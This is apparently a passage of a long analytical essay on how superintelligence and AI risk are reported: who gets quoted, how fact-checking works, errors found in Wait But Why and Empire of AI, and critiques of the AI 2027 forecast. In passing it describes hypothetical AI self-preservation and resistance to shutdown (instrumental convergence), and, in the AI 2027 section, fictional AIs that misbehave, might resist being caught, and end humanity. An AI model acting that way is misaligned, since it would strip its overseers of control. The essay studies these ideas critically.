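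The newest counts come from CARMA, a media-monitoring firm. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports on 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets published in 2025, and gives chief executives a 43% share among the top groups of commentators. Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, adds 26% for academics and 20% for regulators, but describes all three figures as shares of those who talk up AI's benefits. For the first half of 2026, Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed 6,006 articles for the same firm:

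| Group of commentators | Share, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chief executives | 30% |
| Other senior executives | 25% |
| Regulators | 22% |
| Academics | 14% |
| NGOs and think tanks | 3% |
| Creators | 3% |
| Journalists | 2% |
| Unions | 1% |

Academics' share of the voices seems to have fallen by nearly half between 2025 and 2026, but the 2025 figures have no separate group for senior executives other than chief executives, so the two years may not be comparable. Executives of all ranks made up 55% in 2026. Sanchis writes that chief executives supplied almost half of the voices, although her chart shows 30%.

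Her ranking of individual "leading voices" covers only ten chief executives, and their shares add up to 100%. Musk's 30%, Altman's 28% and the 17% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic are therefore shares among those ten, and the list does not show how often journalists turned to Bengio or Yudkowsky. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and found academics the most trusted group on AI and chief executives among the least trusted. The firm advises companies on their communications, so it has little reason to exaggerate that distrust.

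In 2024 Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reviewed the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He concluded that industry leads the coverage and that its claims often go unchallenged. He had co-written both of the Institute's earlier studies, so his conclusion is not independent of them, but he also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors' review of 30 studies, which found mostly positive coverage. He contrasts this with the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented articles that put human extinction ahead of present harms.

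Both findings can be true, because some of the executives issue the warnings. Amodei's share among AI leaders rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in early 2026, and according to Sanchis he spent those months warning of catastrophic risks while in dispute with the US government over military AI. A count by employer shows who was quoted, but not whether they made promises or gave warnings.

### A passage of Wait But Why, coded the same way

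The method also works on long-form accounts. In his second post, Urban names thirteen people between asking when superintelligence will arrive and giving 2060 as the answer. The table lists his description of each person, an occupation code and the view he attributes to them.

| Person | Description in Wait But Why | Code | View of when superintelligence will come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | Professor | Author | Soon |
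| Ben Goertzel | Scientist | AI researcher | Soon |
| Bill Joy | Co-founder of Sun Microsystems | Entrepreneur | Soon |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist | Futurist | Soon |
| Jeremy Howard | Machine learning expert | AI researcher | Soon |
| Paul Allen | Co-founder of Microsoft | Entrepreneur | Not close |
| Gary Marcus | Research psychologist | AI researcher | Not close |
| Ernest Davis | Computer scientist | AI researcher | Not close |
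| Mitch Kapor | Tech entrepreneur | Entrepreneur | Not close |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | Philosopher | Could be soon or much later |
| Hubert Dreyfus | Philosopher | Philosopher | Probably never |
| Vincent Müller | None | Philosopher | None given (ran a survey) |
| James Barrat | Author | Author | None given (ran a poll) |

The selection is fairly even in opinion. Five people expect superintelligence soon, four think it is not close, one is undecided and one doubts it will ever come. Four of the thirteen are AI researchers, three are philosophers, three are entrepreneurs, two are authors and one is a futurist. All are men, as were 94% of the most-cited academics in the Reuters Institute's study.

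The coding is open to dispute. A strict coder would leave out Marcus, a psychologist who writes about the limits of AI, and count three AI researchers. A generous coder might add Vinge, who taught computer science as well as writing science fiction, and Kurzweil, who was a director of engineering at Google, and count six. The share of AI researchers among the thirteen names therefore ranges from 23% to 46%, and each doubtful case moves it by about eight percentage points.

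A count of names also doesn't show how Urban uses the people. He quotes none of them on the question, only the wording of Müller and Bostrom's survey. He writes the debate himself, telling readers what the Kurzweil camp "would counter" and what the doubters "might argue back". By Barakat's distinction, all thirteen are mentioned rather than quoted. The years in the passage come only from the two polls, so the four doubters have no effect on the 2060 figure. Later in the post, Urban gives Kurzweil a long biography and a timeline of his predictions. A better coding scheme would record how much space each person gets and whether any number in the text depends on them.

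### How writers find their experts

Writers who quote famous people don't have to explain why those people's opinions matter. Some, like Hawking, are famous for something other than AI. Among AI academics, the figures from 2019 suggest that fame went with company ties more than with standing among researchers. Repeated quotation also makes famous people more famous. A tabloid reporter told the Reuters Institute about rewording quotations that other journalists had gathered, so a single interview can put the same person into many articles.

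Availability matters most to writers with a deadline. Journalists in the same interviews described going back to people who had already given them a quick and usable answer, because a new source takes time and may turn out dull. One said that broadcasters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to keep using that person for too long. This favours people whose work includes talking to the press. On AI products those are company spokespeople, and on superintelligence they are often staff of advocacy groups and think tanks. The researchers whom Kokotajlo described as too busy to write forecasts are left out. Writers of books and long posts have months rather than hours, so they can reach these researchers if they try. Urban worked largely from what others had published, which limits a writer to people who write for the public.

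In many longer projects, each source suggests the next, which can skew the sample toward the first source's opinion. Barrat's poll of Goertzel's own conference-goers is an extreme case. Suppose that half of a field is worried about superintelligence and half is not, and that each researcher recommends someone of the same opinion 80% of the time. If a writer starts with a worried researcher, the second person has an 80% chance of being worried too. The chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% for the third person and about 61% for the fourth. On average, about three of the first four interviewees will be worried, compared with half of the field. A longer chain dilutes this bias slowly, whereas an equally long second chain starting from an unworried researcher would cancel it in this example.

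Asking experts for a date excludes those who think no date is defensible. They can still appear in the text, as Dreyfus and Bostrom do in Urban's, but "never" and "nobody knows" cannot be averaged. The remaining experts are more certain than their field as a whole, and their dates are generally earlier because "never", the latest possible answer, has no number to count. Müller and Bostrom produced the same effect by leaving "never" out of their medians. A confident date also makes a better headline than a range of a hundred years, so the person who gave it is more likely to be asked again.

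### Who counts as an expert on superintelligence

A writer who avoided all these habits would still have to decide who counts as an expert. This is fairly easy for an existing chatbot, because people have built and tested it. Nobody has built or observed a superintelligence, so people who build today's systems must extrapolate from them, and theorists of highly capable agents must argue from principles that no one has tested at that level. The scheme used by Lüders and her colleagues also recognises journalists and non-fiction writers who know a subject well enough to discuss it with specialists on equal terms. Whether Urban qualified in 2015 depends on how one judges his posts.

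Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined how much people who build AI know about the theory of its risks. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part, about 10%. One concept he asked about was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective is. For example, a machine whose only task is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off and if it acquires more computers. The idea is central to the argument that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if nobody designed it to be hostile.

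Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, about 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. His abstract overstates their unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% "had heard of" the concept. Some ignorance is normal in any specialised field, and 43% were as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. But a third had at most heard of the alignment problem itself.

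The answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents least familiar with the theory were the least worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

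Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature rather than from disagreeing with it. On this view, a famous machine-learning researcher who dismisses the risk may be speaking outside his or her speciality, much as a software developer may know little about computer security. Consistent with this, many of Field's respondents who had never studied the argument accepted its conclusion when they saw it in plain words. Most did not know the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

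The opposite reading is that people who already fear superintelligence read about it, learn its vocabulary and take jobs in the field, while people who find the idea far-fetched spend their time on something else. Similarly, most people who know the terms of astrology believe in it, but their knowledge is no evidence that it works. This reading is plausible for Field's sample because he recruited most of his safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded his work. Some sceptics are also well informed. Dreyfus had followed AI for decades, and Robin Hanson knew Bostrom's argument in detail when he objected to it.

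The correlations do not settle the matter. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion. Each reading may be true of some people, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate them. Questioning the same researchers before and after they learned the theory would help. Field did give his respondents a short text on AI, which changed their views little, but a few minutes' reading does not teach someone a literature.

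Until someone runs such a study, what a writer reports as expert opinion will depend heavily on whom the writer counts as an expert. Field's survey asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, with 5 meaning strong agreement. Safety researchers, at most about ten people, averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. An author who interviews only safety researchers will report alarm, and one who interviews only people in industry will report mild agreement that the risks are overstated, even if both quote everyone accurately.

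## What fact-checking covers and the errors expert readers found

Editorial fact-checking is journalists' term for verifying quotations, names and figures before a piece is published. A piece can pass this check even if the writer chose the wrong experts to quote. PolitiFact and Snopes do a different job, checking claims that are already public. Whether an account of superintelligence goes through editorial fact-checking depends mostly on its format, because some magazines pay people to check and bloggers rarely do.

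### How a magazine checks an article

The checker should be someone who took no part in the reporting or editing, because after weeks on a story the writer and editor may be too close to it or may trust a source more than they should (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018, *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*).

When a draft is finished or nearly finished, the writer gives the checker an annotated copy showing the source of each statement, along with transcripts, documents and phone numbers. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101*, the checker reads the whole piece, marks every fact and contacts sources early, then checks easier facts while waiting for replies. A former magazine intern recalled for Nieman Storyboard (2025) that every checkable fact or quotation in the paper draft was highlighted and numbered to match an entry in a source list,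 which was either a document with the relevant lines marked or a person to phone. At The Atlantic, checkers also verify broad generalisations. Checking takes a few hours for a very short article and months for a complex one with legal risks, according to Rolzhausen's *Word by Word, Line by Line* (2023).

Some people try to withdraw what they said on the record when a checker calls about their quotations. A magazine checker interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review put the accuracy of the piece first and backing up the writer second. Magazines disagree about how much of the text a source may see. Of the editors whom Borel and her colleagues interviewed, 19 allowed nobody to share unpublished material, four let sources review it, and others allowed short excerpts or quotations. A checker at National Geographic complained that sources who hear a paraphrase may answer the wrong question. This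 is a particular problem with a technical subject such as AI, because a researcher who hears only a paraphrase can't spot a misused term in the text itself.

Discover Magazine allowed up to 25 hours to check a 3,100-word feature, or about 124 words an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, to check a 100,000-word book. At the average rates that Borel and her colleagues collected in 2018, roughly $28 to $34 an hour, checking it would cost between $22,000 and $28,000.

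### Who checks in other formats

Newspapers mostly rely on the reporter to check facts. Editors then question anything that looks doubtful, and a copy editor may confirm spellings, dates and statistics against written sources. Several editors described this to Borel and her colleagues as a "sniff test", which catches only errors that sound wrong to the person reading. Other outlets mix the two systems, giving long or legally risky features a full check and leaving short items to the writer and editors. *Science Editing* (2021), a handbook from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, still teaches three models of fact-checking and has a section on doing it on a budget.

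Borel and her colleagues contacted 247 outlets that cover science, and editors at 79 of them completed the survey. Designated checkers checked the facts at 34% of the outlets and copy editors at 15%. At about half, the writers, the editors or both did the checking. Yet 66% of print publications and 68% of digital ones reported a formal fact check, so at some outlets a "formal" check must mean that the writer or editor goes over the piece again. Outlets that take pride in their checking may have been more likely to reply. Columbia Journalism Review's *New study gives State of the Union on science fact-checking* (2018) describes a workshop where only about six of 25 science editors said they worked regularly with fact-checkers. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reporters are now far more often solely responsible for checking their own stories, and the legal department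 has the last word.

The larger difference in the survey was between short news and long features, not between print and digital as many journalists assume. This suggests that a magazine feature on superintelligence gets more checking than the news stories that summarise it. Stories rewritten from other outlets get the least. About half of the outlets that published such stories did not check them at all, and another 19% confirmed only basics such as names and dates.

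Book publishers normally leave checking to the author, who may hire a checker. University presses also send manuscripts to academic reviewers, who judge the argument but seldom trace each figure to its source. Blog and newsletter writers usually edit their own work, and readers check it after publication. Editors at Gizmodo and Ars Technica told Borel and her colleagues that they treat knowledgeable commenters as a source of corrections. YouTube gives a re-uploaded video a new address, so video makers tend to put corrections in the description or a pinned comment, which many viewers never open.

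| Format | Who normally checks the facts | Where a correction appears |
|---|---|---|
| Long magazine feature | A checker who did not report or edit it | A note online, or the letters page in print |
| Newspaper or news site | The reporter, then editors and sometimes a copy editor | A note on the online story, or a later print edition |
| Trade book | The author, or checkers the author hires | Later printings, the e-book, the author's website |
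| Blog or newsletter | The author | The edited text, with or without a note |
| Video channel | The maker, or a checker the maker hires | The description or a pinned comment |

### What checking can and cannot reach

A fact-checker can confirm that a person exists and holds a given post, that a quotation matches the recording and that a figure matches the document. A careful checker will also ask who supports a claim that begins "most researchers think". For a forecast, such as Aschenbrenner's of AGI by 2027, the checker can confirm only that someone made it.

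Checkers can also do little to assess the choice of experts, because they usually work from the sources that the writer supplies. Katie Palmer, then an editor at WIRED, told Borel and her colleagues that it is easy to find support for any conclusion, and said she hoped checkers would search the rest of the literature. Many lack the training to do this, since 87% of the checkers in the survey had no science degree. A checker working on Urban's post could have confirmed every figure in the pooled survey and still approved his date for superintelligence.

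Publishers also check facts to avoid lawsuits, and one editor, who asked for anonymity, saw this as the main value of checking for magazines. On that view, checkers concentrate on statements about living people and companies, because a wrong claim about neurons or a distant date is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. But checking does not always prevent lawsuits. Rolling Stone had a checking process when it published "A Rape on Campus", which it later retracted and which cost it millions of dollars in defamation suits.

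### Muehlhauser's corrections to Wait But Why

The most thorough known check of Urban's posts came four months after publication, when Muehlhauser went through them in order, quoted 30 passages and replied to each. He simply agreed with one passage and offered refinements to many, which he admitted were sometimes nit-picky. He also identified several real errors, some of which mattered more to Urban's argument than others.

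The most damaging error was Urban's statement that scientists had recently emulated the brain of a flatworm one millimetre long. Muehlhauser answered, "No we haven't." The worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped the connections between them. Programmers had used a simplified simulation of this wiring to steer a small robot, but the map does not show how strong each connection is or how each cell behaves. Muehlhauser did not explain any of this, and in 2020 a reader asked below his post why the answer was no, since the video had seemed convincing. He also did not mention that *C. elegans* is a roundworm, not a flatworm.

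Urban used the claim to support one of his routes to AGI, whole brain emulation, or copying a brain in software closely enough for the copy to think. He told readers that with the worm "conquered", an ant might follow before too long and then a mouse. Without a successful worm emulation, this progression lacks its first step. His other routes to AGI do not depend on this progression.

The neuron count was a harmless error. Urban gave the human brain 100 billion neurons, and Muehlhauser pointed to a newer estimate of 86 billion. Suppose that the computing power needed to match a brain rises in proportion to its neurons, and that available computing power doubles every two years. The old figure overstates the requirement by 16%, which amounts to a delay of about five months:

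2 years × log₂(100 ÷ 86) ≈ 0.44 years

Muehlhauser also disputed the claim that the human brain is the most complex object in the known universe, because an African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons. A commenter fairly objected that the number of neurons does not measure complexity, which shows that an expert's corrections need checking too.

Urban also attributed a view to a whole field without naming anyone who held it. He wrote that "most of our current models" for reaching AGI have the AI get there by improving itself. Muehlhauser asked, "Says who?" He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, with self-improvement taking over afterwards. Both men thought self-improvement would carry an AI from AGI to superintelligence, so the objection doesn't undermine Urban's intelligence explosion. It does weaken the impression that AGI could arrive by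 surprise, because engineers who build each step can test it. But Muehlhauser's view was also a forecast, and in *AI 2027* AIs speed up AI research well before they outdo people at everything.

Like Urban, Muehlhauser made claims about the views of whole fields without a count, though he presented his as suspicions. He suspected that "approximately zero" neuroscientists thought anyone could reverse-engineer the brain by 2030 to the degree Urban was discussing, and he made a similar guess about nanotechnologists and advanced nanotechnology in the 2020s.

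Urban also wrote that Kurzweil's predictions had "a pretty good record" of coming true and linked to an article that put the success rate at 86%. That figure came from Kurzweil's own 2010 assessment, and independent graders gave him a much lower score. Forecasters who grade themselves can settle every ambiguous case in their own favour. Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was impressive, and noted that there was nothing to compare it with because nobody else had written down so many specific forecasts over several decades.

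Urban used Kurzweil's prediction record, along with a long biography, to show that Kurzweil was no crackpot. The optimistic half of Urban's second post therefore relies on that record, but his 2060 date and his warning about extinction don't.

In the last of these errors, Urban's footnote for Kurzweil's prediction of advanced nanotechnology by the 2020s cited a page of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* that is not about nanotechnology. The prediction may be real, but Muehlhauser could not tell which one Urban meant. The timing of nanotechnology also affects Kurzweil's date for AGI. A doctoral student in computational nanotechnology commented in 2017 that Kurzweil expected tiny robots to reveal how the brain works, and AGI to follow from that. By that reasoning, a delay in the robots should also delay AGI.

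A magazine checker would probably have caught all five errors by calling a worm biologist, looking up a recent neuron count, asking Urban who held the view about self-improvement, tracing the 86% and checking Kurzweil's book. But a checker could not have settled the point that Muehlhauser thought was perhaps his most important, because it is a contested claim about how AI systems will work. He argued that developers could not add safety at the end, just as a security expert with three years could not make Microsoft Windows unhackable. In October 2017 he modified the paragraph and added a dated footnote acknowledging that researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment will be.

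Muehlhauser was not a neutral reader, since he broadly shared Urban's view and closed his reply by telling gifted mathematicians and computer scientists that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was hiring. This doesn't make his corrections wrong, and several of them made the story less dramatic. One made it more dramatic, because he said that many of the people Urban called nervous were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction. His agreement with Urban probably affected which passages he questioned, and a sceptic such as Robin Hanson would have started with different ones.

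The second Wait But Why post no longer includes the phrase "something called cognitive biases". Muehlhauser had mocked the sentence that blamed people's disbelief on these biases, an explanation he thought as informative as blaming psychology. The passage has no note about the change, though a later sentence still refers to "those biases". The post still gives the pooled date of 2040 and praises Kurzweil's record.

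### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

Hao's book was fact-checked, unlike Urban's posts. Her acknowledgements thank four fact-checkers, who compared the draft with documents and sources and questioned her choice of words. The published book still contained a comparison that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

The comparison concerned a data centre that Google proposed in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Greater Santiago, Chile. Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population. Her endnote takes 169 litres per second from Google's environmental report, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year, and divides it by the local water agency's figure for residential use in 2019, 5,097,946, which gives 1,045. But the agency's figure was in cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the correct ratio is 1.045.

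Masley (2025), who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed the error about six months after publication. He divided the supposed total by the number of residents and got 0.2 litres a day each, about a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. The figure was also inconsistent with another in the same chapter. Hao later reports that a planned Google data centre in Uruguay would use two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people. The Chilean one would have used about twice as much water, but by her figures that equalled the use of some 90 million people.

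The discussion below his post shows how the number got past the checkers. Hao and Masley examined the agency's reply to the freedom of information request that the book relied on. Hao said that the figures had seemed strange to her too. Her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, had asked the agency whether it had confused cubic metres with litres but got no answer. They then asked Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute, who corroborated the numbers. If these sources had the figure from the same agency, their agreement added little. The team had guessed the cause of the error correctly before publication, but printed the figure because a document and several people supported it.

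Masley pointed out that the agency's answer gave numbers without units. The word "litres" came from the request, which the agency had copied into its reply. He also compared the reply with the agency's demand study, which put the whole system's use at about 54 million cubic metres. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of that, which matches the disputed figure almost exactly if the unit is cubic metres.

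According to WIRED (2025), Hao acknowledged the error on Twitter in November, thanked Masley and said she would work with her publisher on a fix. Hao (2025) published a full correction on her website on 17 December. She set out the new calculation, took "full responsibility" and credited Masley for raising the question. She attributed the mistake to the agency's document, which she said gave its figures in litres. She rewrote the sentence to say that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She had sent the new sentence to her publisher, but copies already sold will not change. WIRED's reporter had asked to speak to her, but her publicist said she was taking time off.

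Hao corrected a second passage at the same time. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. That was their estimate of withdrawal, which counts all water taken from a source, including water that power plants use for cooling and return. Consumption counts only water that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. The next sentence of their paper gives an estimate for consumption of 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9% of withdrawal, so a checker who read that far could have caught the error.

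The corrected ratio suggests that the data centre might use as much water as all the residents of a municipality, rather than far more. That would still be serious in a long drought, and Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer. Hao's larger thesis never depended on this ratio alone, although Masley argues that the chapter's story about water fails without it.

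Masley and Hao still disagree about the figure of 169 litres per second, the maximum that Google could draw. Masley notes that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 20% of a similar allowance, and the same share in Cerrillos would be about a fifth of residents' use. Hao replies that assuming lower use at an unbuilt data centre would be speculation, and that companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain for 48% more water at three existing data centres. Hao's wording, "could use", is accurate for a permitted maximum, but a reader could take it to mean use in a normal year. Giving both the maximum and Masley's estimate would prevent that misreading.

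Masley also had a position to defend, having written a widely shared post titled "The AI Water Issue Is Fake". An AI industry lobby group had promoted another of his posts, though he denies that the industry pays him. His critique of Hao contains its own arithmetic error, converting 3.8 million litres a day into 1.77 billion litres a year instead of 1.39 billion. The error has little effect, because the data centre's share of the water system is about 3% either way.

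### Why lists of errors give no error rate

An error rate is a fraction:

error rate = false claims ÷ claims checked

Muehlhauser and Masley reported some of the errors, but neither listed the statements he had checked and found correct. Nobody knows how many checkable claims Urban's posts or Hao's book contain, so the five errors found in the posts and the two found in the book don't give error rates and can't show which is more reliable.

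The error count is also incomplete, since each reader reported only what he happened to notice. If two people check a text independently, a method that biologists use to count animals can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one checker finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second checker caught half of the errors the first one found. If the second checker also caught half of all the errors, the text contains about 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, of which five are on neither list. The estimate is too low when some errors are easier to spot than others, because both checkers then tend to find the same ones.

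Openness also affects how many errors come to light. Masley could find the source of Hao's mistake quickly because Hao's endnote showed the calculation and both inputs. Nobody can trace an error this way in a claim that Aschenbrenner drew from San Francisco gossip. Authors who publish corrections also look worse than authors who ignore their critics. Borel and her colleagues cite a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers in which 97% of errors went uncorrected. One journalist told them of editors who had fixed mistakes without a note, as happened with Urban's post.

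A fair comparison would start with a random sample of checkable claims from each account, leaving out forecasts and opinions. Two people who did not know which account a claim came from would each check it against the best available evidence, not only the author's own source. They would need about 430 claims from each account to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. Few blog posts contain that many, so researchers could compare short accounts only as a group.

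They would also have to grade each error by what depends on it. Without such grading, the errors in the number of neurons in the brain and in the water use of Cerrillos would count equally, although correcting the first moves a date by about five months and correcting the second divides a central comparison by a thousand.

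## How AI 2027 was reviewed, criticised and revised

*AI 2027* makes many dated predictions, which anyone can score once the dates have passed. Those scores can show how reliable the account is, which a list of errors cannot. Its authors also published the models behind their dates, answered critics, accepted bets and graded their own predictions, which makes it the easiest of the six accounts to check.

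### How the authors built it

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025 as the sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the 2021 post's date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he worked for OpenAI, so the sequel had to wait until he left. Lifland is a superforecaster who ranks first in a forecasting programme at RAND, a research institute.

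The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, drawing on their tabletop exercises and on comments from outside readers. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. After finishing a dark one, they added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises, so having two endings does not mean they thought both equally likely.

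In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs named Agent-1 to Agent-5. The company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher, Agent-4, by September. Roughly 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times the speed of human thought, and superintelligence soon follows. In the dark ending, humanity survives in 2035 only as stored genomes and brain scans.

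The authors' stated goal is predictive accuracy, but they would not defend every sentence as a prediction. Benchmark scores, company revenues and milestone dates are forecasts, and supplements to the scenario explain many of them. The president's private worries are fiction. Other details fall in between, because the authors saw many possible outcomes and the plot needed one. For example, the fictional AIs come to value self-preservation and the other subgoals of instrumental convergence for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any specific guess about an AI's goals would be unlikely to be right.

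The researcher Wei Dai questioned the scene in which humans catch Agent-4 misbehaving and lock its shared memory, since an AI that capable would probably notice and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it before publication but kept the scene because he could imagine ways for it to happen. For example, Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics. This defence shows only that the scene is possible, which is not enough to justify it as a forecast.

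### A chain of unlikely steps

The best-known criticism is that the story needs too many things to go right. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argued that each passage describes something less likely than the one before, and that one missed step moves everything after it back. The arithmetic is sound. Suppose a story has five steps and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

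The whole story has only a one in three chance, even though each step is likely. Marcus used much lower probabilities, 5% for each of eight independent steps, and got about four chances in 100 billion. He concluded that the probability of AIs replacing humanity within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero".

Marcus's result depends on his assumption that the steps are independent. They are linked, because an AI that can do most AI research makes the next breakthrough more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all eight happen is about 1%. That is still small, but more than 200 million times Marcus's figure.

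The authors reply that they chose to depict "one of many possible futures" in order to be concrete, and Kokotajlo agrees that this exact sequence is extremely improbable. But many other sequences could also end in superintelligence, so the probability of this one does not give the probability of that outcome. If one step arrives two years late, the date changes but the ending may not. Marcus's multiplication therefore refutes a claim that the authors did not make, and the dispute is about the combined probability of all the sequences that end in superintelligence.

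Marcus's point about readers is harder to answer. He compares the scenario with the "Linda" problem of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Added details make a story feel more likely even though they make it less likely. Marcus also noticed that the scenario turns to a briefing of the president at the point where readers might ask how Agent-3 works. Telling readers that the scenario is one path among many doesn't undo either effect.

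### The models behind the dates

AI 2027's timelines forecast relied partly on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its growth is exponential. The forecast gave weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

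Peter Johnson, who posts on the forum LessWrong, objected that this curve was so strong that its starting point barely mattered. Even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. An example shows why. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time needed for n doublings is

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

Ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44, and the total never exceeds 50. An AI that starts with a time horizon 1,000 times shorter needs about ten extra doublings, which add only 11 months, compared with 50 if every doubling took five months.

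The *AI 2027* team admitted that it had implemented the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" that fails for arbitrary starting points. It replied that recent AIs may be on such a trend, whereas a sloth is not, and that it had relied more on a second method, which estimates the gaps between benchmark success and real work. It also agreed to make clearer how heavily the trend influenced the results. The reply answers the joke better than it answers the criticism, because if a model gives nearly the same date for very different starting points, the date comes mostly from the assumption about doublings and hardly from the data.

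FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the forecast, had also predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters thought. Marcus pointed out that only one of the three forecasts in the supplement gave at least a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027.

The team has since replaced the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without programmers, and that disagreements about superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. Their preferred method now extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, since an uplift of one means no help at all. The target is the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather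 lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months

Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value used for the present uplift. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound was 1.04, from a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and starting there would move the date to 2030. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 4 in a survey, but people may overrate how much a tool helps them.

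Another criticism concerned the period after the coder arrives. The authors estimated that, without help from AI, research would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and the scenario fits this into about one. Steve Newman, a critic who put the required acceleration at 250 times, called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

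Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If 5% of the work stays at human speed, the whole can get at most 20 times faster. For a 250-fold speed-up, at most 0.4% of the work can stay at human speed.

The team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AIs are better than the best people at every part of research, no part has to stay at human speed. He accepted that a shortage of computing power might still hold research back, because experiments need chips. But he guessed that the best employees at AI companies use chips about ten times as well as the median employee, and that an AI well beyond the best employees could use them 100 times better than those employees do. Nobody has observed research judgement that far above the human range, so this part of the forecast rests on extrapolation.

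### Bets in place of fact-checking

Unlike fact-checking, a bet can test a forecast. The two sides agree in advance on the claim, the deadline and the judge. The AI 2027 team invited sceptics to bet and had confirmed two bets within weeks of publication. The software executive Guillermo Rauch will judge the $100 bet with Diego Basch on the superhuman coder forecast.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The judges, in April 2028, will be some subset of the forecasting scholar Philip Tetlock, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Daniel Eth, and the three best AIs of the day. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so he breaks even on average only if his chance of being right is

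800 ÷ (800 + 100) ≈ 89%

The team needs an 11% chance of winning to break even on the bet, but the member who announced it called the odds "criminal" and wrote that the team was basically giving Kulveit money. Taken literally, this means that at least one member thought the new scenario had less than an 11% chance of matching the old one.

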